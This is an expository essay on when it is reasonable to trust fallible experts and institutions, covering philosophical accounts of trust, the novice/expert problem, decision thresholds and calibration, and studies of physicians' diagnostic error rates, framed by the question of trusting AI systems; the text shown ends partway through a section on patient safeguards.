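# Trust in fallible experts and institutions, and what it implies for trust in AI systems

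## What does it mean to trust an expert, an institution or a machine?

To trust experts and institutions is to accept their judgements when you can't check their work. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, ask when this is reasonable. Moral philosophers also study trust, because trusting others gives them an opportunity to do harm.

A physician tells a patient that a lump is benign, and the patient goes home without having seen the tissue sample or knowing how to read one. A newspaper reader believes that a foreign bank has failed because a correspondent reported it. A defendant in a criminal trial is bound by the verdict of a jury that deliberates in private, and may know what happened on the night but cannot check whether the jurors weighed the evidence properly. Pathologists do misread slides, newspapers print corrections and appeal courts overturn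 convictions, so all of these people depend on people and institutions that sometimes make mistakes.

A person might ask an AI system, such as a chatbot, whether a lump needs a biopsy, whether a bank really failed or whether to accept a plea offer. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can trust such a system or only rely on it, but either way the person has to act on an answer without being able to inspect the work behind it.

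### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is the broadest of the notions involved. The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 1994 that to rely on something happening is to make plans on the supposition that it will. Many philosophers accept this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. It allows a person to rely on something while doubting it, as a hiker does when she steps onto a footbridge even though the planks make her nervous.

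Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added. Someone who trusts another person accepts some vulnerability to them and relies on them to be both competent and willing to do the thing in question. Trust is therefore an attitude of the person who trusts. Trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they trust, and it consists of competence at the task and, on most accounts, willingness to do it. Either can exist without the other, as when patients trust a quack or avoid a good physician.

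The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust can be "warranted". Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because the person has good evidence, and well-grounded when the person or thing trusted is trustworthy. A patient who checks a surgeon's licence, asks colleagues about her and reads her published results has justified trust, even if she faked those results. A patient who picks a surgeon because he likes the name, and happens to get an excellent one, has well-grounded trust that is not justified. The difference matters for any advice about experts because a patient can look for better evidence but can do almost nothing to make a surgeon better.

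The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. A patient may trust a surgeon to repair a knee but not to manage a pension. The moral philosopher Annette Baier preferred "A trusts B with valued thing C", which shows that B can fail by doing too much. In her example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind. Some philosophers doubt that the three-part form is basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports Paul Faulkner's objection that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind. The form still fits physicians, newspapers and courts well enough, and it makes a question such as "do you trust doctors?" seem incomplete until someone specifies what the doctors are trusted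 to do. The same is true of an AI system, which one person may use to shorten a letter and another to work out a dose.

### What trust adds to reliance

The best-known attempt to say what trust adds to reliance is Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier argues that betrayal becomes possible when one person counts on another's goodwill. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were counting only on his habits. She also describes customers who keep buying from a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits, without trusting anybody. In everyday speech people use the word more loosely,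 as when they say they trust the ice to hold. Faulkner calls this the predictive sense of trust, meaning reliance together with a belief that things will turn out well. Someone who trusts in this sense can be disappointed but not betrayed.

Hardin explained the difference between trust and reliance in terms of self-interest. On his "encapsulated interest" account, a trustworthy person adopts the other party's interests as their own because they want the relationship to continue. A family physician who wants to keep her patients has a reason to care how they fare. The main objection is that this seems to describe only reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His interest makes his conduct predictable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they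 knew the reason for it.

Baier's goodwill account easily handles the case of the employer, since he doesn't really care about the women. But goodwill seems unnecessary for trust, because people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. Relying on someone's goodwill also seems insufficient for trust, since, as Holton observed, a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

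Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, defined trust without reference to motives. She argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch relies on the colleague, but has no fair complaint when there are no leftovers unless the two had agreed to eat together. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* applies the idea to medicine. A doctor who has no commitment to prescribe opioids and suggests another treatment gives the patient no ground for distrust, but a doctor who neglects the patient's health does. Critics cite a counterexample from Andrew Kirton, in which an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk trusted his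 rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The rescuers kept to their duty, and he felt betrayed. If his reaction makes sense, people sometimes trust others to break a commitment.

None of these accounts has won general acceptance, but Hawley's suits professions and institutions better than Baier's because it allows a commitment to come from a role. A judge owes the defendant a fair hearing whether or not she feels warmth towards him, and such warmth would give the prosecution reason to want another judge.

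Institutions also lack most of what makes trust grow between two people. In *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020), Alfano and Huijts follow the philosopher Karen Jones in calling someone trustworthy in a given domain if she is competent in it and would treat another person's reliance on her as a compelling reason to act as expected. In a small community, goodwill from shared experience and fear for one's reputation can both make people responsive in this way, and others learn through gossip who is. A hospital or a ministry deals with thousands of strangers. Alfano and Huijts describe two ways people can reliably signal that they respond to those who depend on them. They can be open about their reasoning as well as their results, or someone whom others already trust can vouch for them and be answerable for them. Most patients' confidence in a surgeon they have just met rests on a chain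 of such vouching.

Every account of trust requires the physician to be competent, so the dispute over motives matters less than it may seem when a patient is deciding whether to take a pill. The physician's motive, whether interest, goodwill or commitment, affects what she will do when something unforeseen happens or nobody is looking, and what the patient may hold against her afterwards.

### Dependence on what others know

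Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is hopeless and, worse, irrational to try to stop depending on others and look into things for oneself. He began by listing things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular kind. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to do it for relativity physics at all.

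Hardwig answered that a person can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it. Suppose that A, an expert, has good evidence for a claim, while B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, and perhaps could not follow it. B's belief in the claim is still rational if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons, for instance because B knows that A has done the necessary research. Otherwise, the more a society came to know, the less rational each of its members would be, since each would hold a smaller share of the evidence, and this seemed absurd to Hardwig.

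Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's central example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, about short-lived "charmed" particles. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build and improve. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, and five groups measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Hardwig wrote that many contributors to such an article will not know how a given number in it came about. If the result counts as knowledge, then either people can know things on the strength of evidence that only others hold, or the research community as a whole knows the result and no single member does. Hardwig left the choice to his readers. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) takes up the first possibility and proposes a way in which trust can ground justified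 belief and knowledge.

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any statement from which a hearer learns something, in or out of court, including a lab report, a news story or a timetable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses a stranger's directions to the station as its standard example. Some philosophers, of whom Tony Coady is the best known, hold that a hearer may trust testimony by default. Others, such as Elizabeth Fricker, hold that the hearer needs good reasons to trust it, especially when something important is at stake.

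Hardwig also drew a stronger conclusion, that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they acknowledge as an expert. He allowed exceptions when the layperson has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has bowed to pressure from them. He also granted that a careful person will sometimes fall for a false claim to expertise, and that even the best experts of the day may turn out to be wrong. Experts can be wrong and still meet his definition, which is that they have carried out sustained inquiry, in a field where inquiry helps, and are therefore less likely to be mistaken than people who have not. Outsiders still have to work out who meets that definition, which Hardwig called an "often excruciating practical problem".

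### Trusting and checking

Experts can be mistaken or dishonest, which is a reason to monitor them, but many philosophers think that monitoring people conflicts with trusting them. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, after which it is hard to say that any trust remains.

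Someone who trusts a brother not to harm anybody will resist signs that he has done so, and the philosopher Judith Baker has argued that trusting a friend can require setting aside evidence of guilt. Hardin, by contrast, held that rational trust involves a rough estimate that the other person will prove trustworthy, corrected as new evidence comes in. Critics answer that an attitude so open to revision can only be partial trust.

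The critics may be right about brothers, but a patient owes a physician no such loyalty. It would be strange for a physician to expect patients to disbelieve a lab result for her sake. Baier thought that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, or at least the absence of good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. She also suggested that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. Trust of this kind doesn't need constant checking, and it can still end when bad news arrives.

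It also helps that the person who trusts doesn't have to do the inspecting. A licensing board, an auditor or a colleague in the operating theatre can watch the surgeon, and the patient can trust the surgeon partly because they do. Some precautions don't involve surveillance at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who lends a teenager the car for a summer job and buys extra insurance, which prepares for a crash without monitoring the teenager's driving.

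Epistemologists use the word "defeater" for evidence that removes the justification for a belief. A defeater should end trust, or at least suspend it, and it can work in two ways. Suppose a physician tells a patient that a lump is benign. If the lump doubles in size within a month, that is evidence against the belief itself. If the hospital calls to say that the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples, that undermines the source of the belief. The patient has no new reason to think the lump is malignant, but no longer has a reason to think it benign. Hardwig's exceptions, in which the expert has a stake in the answer or a colleague to protect, are defeaters of this second kind. Further evidence can defeat a defeater, as when the laboratory finds the right sample and confirms the first result. Trust stays open to correction when the person who trusts can learn of defeaters and is prepared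 to act on them.

### How likely must the source be to be right?

Since no expert is always right, a person needs to know how much error is tolerable. Elementary decision theory gives a rule. Let G be what the person gains by relying on the source if it is right, and L what they lose by relying on it if it is wrong, both compared with not relying on it at all. Let p be the probability that the source is right. Relying then brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average when

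pG > (1 − p)L, that is, when p > L/(L + G).

A traveller in an unfamiliar city asks a passer-by the way to the station. Compared with finding his own way, good directions would save him 20 minutes and bad ones would add 10. Following the directions saves time on average if the chance that they are right is above a threshold of 10/(10 + 20), or one third. A passer-by who is right half the time would save him five minutes on average.

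Now suppose the traveller has a train to catch. Without help he would reach the station more slowly but still in time, whereas bad directions would make him miss the train and wait two hours for the next. L rises to 120 minutes and the threshold to 120/140, about 86%. The same passer-by, who is right 80% of the time, is no longer reliable enough to follow.

The threshold for relying on a source rises with the stakes, but it never reaches 100% as long as there is something to gain. Relying on a fallible source can therefore be reasonable at any finite stakes. If we demanded infallibility, we could not rely on physicians, newspapers, courts or passers-by. For some decisions, though, the threshold is very close to 100%. If a wrong diagnosis of "benign" would harm the patient 200 times as much as a right one would help, the physician has to be right more than 99.5% of the time, which is a good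 reason to do a second test.

A chance to correct mistakes lowers the accuracy a source needs to be worth trusting. Suppose the traveller would notice the error at a signpost, early enough to make up the time by taxi, for a fare they consider as bad as losing 30 minutes. L drops from 120 to 30, the threshold falls to 60%, and the passer-by who is right 80% of the time is again worth following. Insurance, appeals and follow-up appointments also reduce L without making the source more accurate.

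This rule covers reliance, not betrayal or goodwill. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* contrasts reliance, which responds to practical reasons, with trust, which does not. The rule also distinguishes what a person stands to gain or lose, which can settle whether to rely on a source, from evidence that the source is right. People easily confuse the two. A patient in an emergency room may do well to trust the physician because trust keeps her calm, but her need for calm does not raise p.

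The hard part is estimating how likely a source is to be right. A source can help by stating how sure it is, if its stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the source is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

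Calibrated confidence can be more useful than a high average to someone with a threshold to meet. Imagine a source that gets 78 of 80 questions right in one group and 12 of 20 in another, for an average of 90%. If it gives every answer in the same assured tone, a user who knows only the average will rely on all 100, because 90% clears the traveller's 86% threshold. If it marked the 20 weaker answers as 60% likely to be right, the user could check those and accept the rest. A physician does something similar when she says that she is fairly sure but would like a scan.

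## How can a layperson judge experts they cannot check?

A patient who asks for a second opinion may find that two equally confident physicians disagree about whether to operate. The patient knows too little medicine to tell which of them is right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem and asked whether a layperson, while remaining a layperson, can have good reason to trust one supposed expert over another. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates already wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

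A third physician could judge the other two by comparing what they say with her own views on the case. The patient has no views about surgery, or none he trusts enough to use, so he has to judge the physicians instead of their claims. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Such checks are harder to run on experts, because their advantage lies in what they know and how they reason.

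Reputation doesn't prove expertise either. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, far more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions in it. A person can have a reputation for expertise without meeting this definition.

### Blind trust and default trust

Hardwig wrote in a later article that a layperson's trust in experts is at least partly blind. Goldman took this to imply that laypeople may gain knowledge from experts but cannot be rationally justified in trusting them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Hardwig's earlier view that a layperson can have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief. Goldman asked what the layperson's reasons might be.

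The philosopher Tyler Burge shared Coady's view that hearers may trust testimony by default. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. They don't need any experience of how reliable speakers are. Goldman replied that what the hearer learns about the speaker still matters a great deal. For example, someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed can justifiably believe a voice that describes the make and colour of each passing car, but not after they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

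The patient whose two physicians disagree needs evidence about the physicians themselves to choose between them. Burge's principle entitles him to believe each of them until he has reason not to, but he can't believe both, and the principle gives him no way to choose. Blind trust has the same problem, because he could place it in either physician. Goldman lists five sources of evidence he could use: the arguments the physicians give, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

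### The experts' arguments

Much of what experts say in a debate is esoteric, in Goldman's term, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether it is true. A novice usually can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion either, but can see how each expert responds to the other. If one expert rebuts every point the other maks, and the other never rebuts any in return, the first probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman thought this evidence should be used carefully, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

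In January 2019, German television viewers had to judge between two experts who disagreed about air pollution. The European Union's legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and German cities were considering bans on diesel cars to meet it. The German Society for Pneumology, drawing on 400 scientific papers, had argued that even lower concentrations harm elderly and ill people. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, objected that if this were true, smokers would die within months, because they inhale concentrations a million times higher. He met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a talk show. Grundmann, who uses the case as a test in the handbook chapter *Experts*, describes Köhler as quick-witted and Wichmann as awkward, constantly citing numbers and studies. The audience was at a loss and Köhler seemed slightly more convincing, although the overwhelming majority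 of scientific experts agreed with Wichmann.

Grundmann doubts that debating performance is substantial evidence of expertise. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

### Agreement and credentials

A patient whose two physicians disagree might ask ten more. If nine side with the first, their agreement supports that physician's view only if they made up their own minds. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A short probability calculation shows that a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word. Agreement does add evidence when the others did their own experiments, or when they examined the first expert's reasoning and would have rejected it had it been bad. For this reason, Goldman would not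 tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

The novice must then determine how independent the experts are, and Levy argues that this takes expertise. Scientists constantly and rightly rely on one another. For example, a biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory accepts it partly on trust and would doubt a hypothesis that conflicted with it. Only someone who knows a field well can judge how much of this reliance is healthy. People who reject the consensus on climate change exploit this difficulty by granting that most climate scientists agree but calling the agreement groupthink.

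Degrees, licences and professional posts are easier to look up. They show that established members of a profession once judged someone competent, which is useful when the person on the other side is a quack. They are less useful in lasting disputes, because both sides usually have them. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who later allied himself with the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Credentials also tend to last longer than the competence they certify. Peter Duesberg, for example, made his name as a virologist and later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

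### Interests and biases

When two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, most of us believe the other. Interests can also distort honest opinions. An expert witness who regularly appears for the defence has a financial reason to give strong testimony, since future work depends on it. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations. The gap gives a reader who knows nothing about oncology a reason to check who funded a study, though it doesn't prove that the company studies were wrong. Companies may prefer to fund research on drugs that already look promising.

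This evidence is of little use when both sides have something to gain. Climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, as their critics point out. Levy doesn't think these pressures are as strong as those on lobbyists, but he doubts that a novice who is seriously unsure whom to trust could tell. A whole discipline can also be biased, for example if its members habitually exaggerate their findings to attract funding. Agreement within the field would then reflect the bias, and the novice would find no unbiased member to compare the others with.

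### Track records

Goldman thought that an expert's past performance might be the novice's best evidence. But to score the expert's past answers, a novice seems to need the right answers, and a person who had those would not be a novice.

His solution is that a statement only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check at another. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of such events keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the astronomer has information or a method that other people lack, without learning what it is. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say which part to replace, but can tell after the repair whether the room is cool. Luck is an unlikely explanation for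 these successes, because many of these questions have an enormous number of wrong answers. For example, a physician who picks a drug that cures the patient has picked it from tens of thousands.

Checking a few experts can also give laypeople reason to trust many they haven't checked. If an engineer's bridges stand up, there is some reason to trust the engineers she trained and those she recommends. Track records can therefore give credentials and agreement some of the support they lack on their own.

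Some successes prove less than they seem to. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In public disputes, experts may not agree on what happened. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another linked it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, yet there is evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice can hardly judge the accuracy of economists' and epidemiologists' forecasts about lockdowns if specialists still disagree about the death toll of a past recession. Grundmann adds that historians and philosophers make few predictions of this kind, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople can't follow the results. Goldman admits that jurors have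 no opportunity to research the expert witnesses they hear.

Even complete and accurate records can mislead. Huang's *Track Records* simulated scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, updated their beliefs with some error, and could see how well everyone had predicted the tosses so far. In one version they used only their own tosses, and in the other they also consulted the colleagues with the best records. Across 600 runs of 100 rounds, consulting the best performers made the community less accurate on average, and the most sought-after scientists were much less likely to be the most accurate. This happened because the others moved towards the opinions of a few scientists who had been lucky early on, and everyone's predictions then became too similar to distinguish them by their records.

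In Huang's model, accuracy improved greatly when the simulated scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone. Bruner and Holman's model, in which people learn slowly whom to consult, gave more hopeful results, so the effect depends on how quickly reputations form. Huang's model is about scientists judging each other, but it matters to laypeople who pick an expert by prestige, because a field's most prominent figures may owe their position to an early success that other researchers built on too soon.

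### Tests that citizens can apply

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more confident in laypeople. She proposed criteria for judging scientists that anyone with a high-school education and web access could use. The first is expertise, which she ranks from laypeople, to scientists in other fields, to active researchers in the relevant field, to that field's leaders. The second is honesty. Conflicts of interest, faked data and quotations out of context all cast doubt on it. The third is epistemic responsibility, meaning that scientists answer to other researchers. They fail this test if they avoid peer review, take their ideas to the press before showing them to colleagues, or keep repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it.

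Anderson illustrates the last of these failings with a man who denies evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The man repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A listener who knows nothing about anatomy can tell that he hasn't answered. If he had claimed, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener could not have faulted him for failing to answer. So a listener can use this test to spot stubborn opponents more easily than sophisticated ones.

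Her last criterion is consensus among experts who pass the other tests. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until these experts agree, and then to accept the consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent. To show that laypeople can do this, she looked up global warming, starting from a Google search and the Wikipedia article it led to. The linked articles included a 2004 survey of peer-reviewed climate papers. Three quarters of the papers endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate, a quarter dealt with methods or the distant past and took no position, and none rejected the idea. Many Americans still doubted it. Anderson attributed this to irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with one's values.

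Her ranking of expertise is less helpful when the experts who disagree come from different fields. During the Covid-19 pandemic, equally eminent scientists disagreed about whether children should attend primary school in person, and laypeople could not tell from the scientists' qualifications whose discipline mattered most.

### Believing experts and following their advice

The school question was also partly about what mattered most, and expertise doesn't settle that. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) distinguishes epistemic trust, believing something because an expert says so, from recommendation trust, believing that one should do something because an expert says so. A person can reasonably have epistemic trust in an expert without recommendation trust.

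He adapts a case from the medical literature. A 43-year-old woman has breast cancer that shows no sign of having spread. Her doctor explains the options, recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and warns that the chemotherapy will mean months of great discomfort. She believes everything he tells her about the disease. But she has recently divorced and gone back to work, and she suspects that he has thought only about reducing the medical risk. She can doubt his recommendation without making a mistake in reasoning. To deserve her trust in his recommendation as well as his facts, the doctor has to understand her priorities and base his advice on them, though he doesn't have to share them.

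The same gap can exist between public health experts and the public. Bennett describes a member of an ethnic minority who accepts the scientists' account of the pandemic but suspects that advice to work from home suits office workers better than people in low-paid service jobs. Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility still help this person, since an expert who misleads the public or ignores questions deserves less trust both as a source of facts and as an adviser. Her tests of expertise and consensus help much less. A doctorate in epidemiology is not evidence that someone knows what other people care about, and a person who feels shut out by a highly educated elite may take unanimous advice from scientists as a sign that the scientists all have the same priorities.

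### The case for giving up

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/2-expert problem. He starts from "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field judges a question in another. For example, a virologist trespasses when she decides for herself whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs, and her expertise in virology does not make her verdict reliable. A novice also needs knowledge of the field to judge which of two groups of specialists is biased, or which group's members depend too much on each other. There is no reason to expect the novice to do better than the virologist. Once people realise they reached a belief in this way, they have a reason to doubt it, which philosophers call a "defeater".

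Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and often gain knowledge that way, but he says they use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the *New York Times* trusts the professor it quotes, and someone who trusts Fox News trusts the expert it invites. Neither checks the expert's record, and both respond sensibly to the caption or introduction. If one of them ends up with false beliefs about the climate, this is usually because they started out trusting the wrong sources, and applying the criteria more carefully would not help. Levy argues that where a track record is easy to read, people have already read it and the dispute has ended.

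This argument is persuasive for long public controversies in which one side has money and a motive to confuse people. It is less so for the patient with two surgeons, because the patient can ask how often each has performed the operation and how their patients fared. Some checks also take much less knowledge than settling the dispute would. Grundmann points out that a viewer of the German talk show could have learned from Wikipedia that Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides, while Köhler ran a hospital and had never done any. The viewer could have seen why that mattered without weighing the 400 papers. Levy could answer that this difference matters only to people who already trust researchers.

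### Leaving the sorting to institutions

Grundmann regards agreement among experts as the best sign that a view is right, but he sees that laypeople can't use it until they know who the experts are. His solution is to rely on the scientific community to select them. When that community works properly, it admits people with training or talent, stays open to different methods and viewpoints, makes its members compete and rewards them for criticising one another. A layperson then only needs to find out whether someone belongs to the relevant research community and what most of that community thinks. Anyone who learns, perhaps from a journalist, that a science has stopped meeting its own standards should stop relying on it. Soviet genetics under Trofim Lysenko and race theory in Nazi Germany, for example, excluded dissenting views.

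Levy also turns to institutions, though he expects less of the layperson. As towns grew and personal reputation stopped protecting people from bad goods and bad debts, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules partly replaced it. He would like similar institutions for information, to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make genuine experts easier to notice than charlatans. He warns that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse such powers.

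The two still disagree about people who distrust the institutions. Grundmann thinks laypeople probably know how science selects its members, but those who deny it are the ones who most need help. Track records may help them, because a person who believes nothing astronomers say can still see an eclipse happen when they predicted it. A successful prediction is a reason to respect the training and criticism that produced it, but it lends little support to fields whose results outsiders cannot observe.

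Institutions can also make the layperson's question easier. A patient who relies on a licensing board to watch surgeons needs to know only whether the board removes the bad ones. A journalist with no surgical training can check this by finding out what happened to surgeons whose patients died.

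## Why is it reasonable to rely on physicians who make mistakes?

Even if a licensing board removed every dangerous surgeon, patients would still be treated by competent physicians who sometimes make mistakes. The frequency of these mistakes is hard to measure because a missed disease may not appear in the records until someone diagnoses it, and reviewers who read the same records disagree about which delays were mistakes.

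### How often physicians miss a diagnosis

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because physicians miss a dangerous disease or recognise it too late. The researchers took the number of new cases of 15 dangerous diseases from hospital discharge records and cancer registries, then multiplied it by the share of cases that physicians had missed in earlier clinical studies and by the share of missed cases that end in serious harm. For stroke, they estimated that physicians miss about 166,000 of 952,000 cases a year (17.5%) and that 94,000 people are seriously harmed as a result. They then scaled up the total to cover other diseases. Physicians missed 1.5% of heart attacks, 62% of spinal abscesses, and about 11% of all dangerous vascular events,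 infections and cancers.

The researchers gave a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000 for the total. The weakest step is from errors to harm, which Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, pointed out rests on five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the five asked physicians to recall an error, and people probably remember the disastrous ones. Two others selected records that already showed signs of trouble. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably made its rate too low. They also questioned the assumption that missing a patient's secondary illness does as much harm as missing the main one. Counting only main diagnoses gives 549,000, which they thought was probably closer to the truth. They preferred to say that errors contributed to these harms, since without a control group it is hard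 to know how many patients would have fared badly anyway. Neither estimate includes people harmed by treatment for a disease they didn't have.

Other researchers look for errors by reading patients' records. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two internists read the records of 347 randomly ordered patients from five Swiss hospitals. They concluded that physicians had missed a chance to make a correct and timely diagnosis in 52 of them, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). The errors harmed 43 of the 52, usually by prolonging their illness or hospital stay, and five suffered major harm, such as a life-threatening event. But both reviewers independently found an error in only 18 patients. Most of the other cases were counted after discussion, and a different pair of reviewers might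 have reached different conclusions about them. BMJ Group's *Most preventable, underscoring need for new approaches to surveillance, say researchers* (2024) reports that a similar study at a single American centre found harmful errors in 7% of patients, compared with 12% in the Swiss hospitals. Marx and colleagues suggest that their broader definition of error explains part of the difference.

Error rates are higher in autopsy studies. *Diagnostic Errors in Obstetric Morbidity and Mortality* cites a systematic review of autopsy series in which the median rate of major errors was 23.5%. This rate can't be applied to patients in general, because autopsies cover only people who died, and physicians may be more likely to request one when a death puzzles them.

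The risk also depends on why a patient sees a physician. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate the chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis at less than 0.1% per visit, because most visits don't involve a dangerous disease. The figure for stroke is more relevant to someone whose arm has suddenly gone weak. In the Swiss hospitals, patients with active cancer or with a psychiatric or cognitive disorder had about twice the odds of an error as other patients.

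None of these figures shows that patients would do better without physicians. Physicians miss 17.5% of strokes, but someone who stays home with a stroke for that reason gives up an 82.5% chance of a timely diagnosis. According to Newman-Toker and colleagues, a correct initial diagnosis is associated with a roughly fivefold reduction in death or disability from ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain.

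### Acting on a test that is often wrong

Physicians also have to act on evidence that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that a disease affects 1% of patients, and that a test detects 90% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, 100 of them have the disease, and 90 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 5%, or 495, also test positive. So 585 people get a positive result and only 90 of them are ill:

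P(disease given a positive result) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%.

A physician who told all 585 people with positive results that they had the disease would be wrong about 85% of them. A positive result is still useful, because it raises the probability of disease from 1% to 15%, which is high enough to justify looking further. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 of the 90 ill people and about 25 of the 495 healthy ones will test positive again. Someone with two positive results then has about a 77% probability of having the disease. Repeating the same test may achieve much less, because a harmless substance in the blood that caused a false positive the first time would probably cause another. It is therefore better to confirm the result by a different method.

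A patient who tests negative has about a 1 in 940 chance of having the disease, since the test misses 10 of the 100 ill people and clears 9,405 healthy ones. The physician can reasonably send these patients home and ask them to come back if symptoms appear.

How much more testing a positive result needs depends on the stakes, as in the threshold rule explained earlier. If an operation harms a healthy person as much as it helps an ill one, the disease has to be more than 50% likely before operating makes sense, which takes two positive tests. If a mild drug helps an ill person ten times as much as it harms a healthy one, the threshold is only about 9%, so the physician can start the drug after the first positive test and stop it if the second is negative.

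This works only if somebody revises the diagnosis. Marx and colleagues describe a patient who arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. Physicians diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and gave antibiotics. They also suspected a blood clot in the lungs but couldn't do the usual scan because of an iodine allergy, so they gave blood thinners without confirming the clot. When the patient got worse overnight, they blamed the suspected clot. The patient had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue under the skin, and had emergency surgery the next morning. The reviewers faulted the physicians for giving too much weight to a competing diagnosis and failing to recognise the urgency. Giving blood thinners before the diagnosis was certain may well have been reasonable, but continuing to blame a clot as the patient deteriorated delayed surgery by several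 hours.

### What protects the patient

Most patients can't do these calculations or tell when a physician should have changed course, so they depend on other safeguards, each of which catches only some failures.

Training and licensing keep out people who don't know medicine. Klincewicz notes in *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that occultists and charlatans used to be common, and that trust in doctors grew as medicine became a profession. Qualified physicians can still overlook things. Among the Swiss patients with a diagnostic error, physicians had failed to consider the right diagnosis, or considered it late, in 77% of cases. In 60%, they had failed to order a necessary test or ordered it late.

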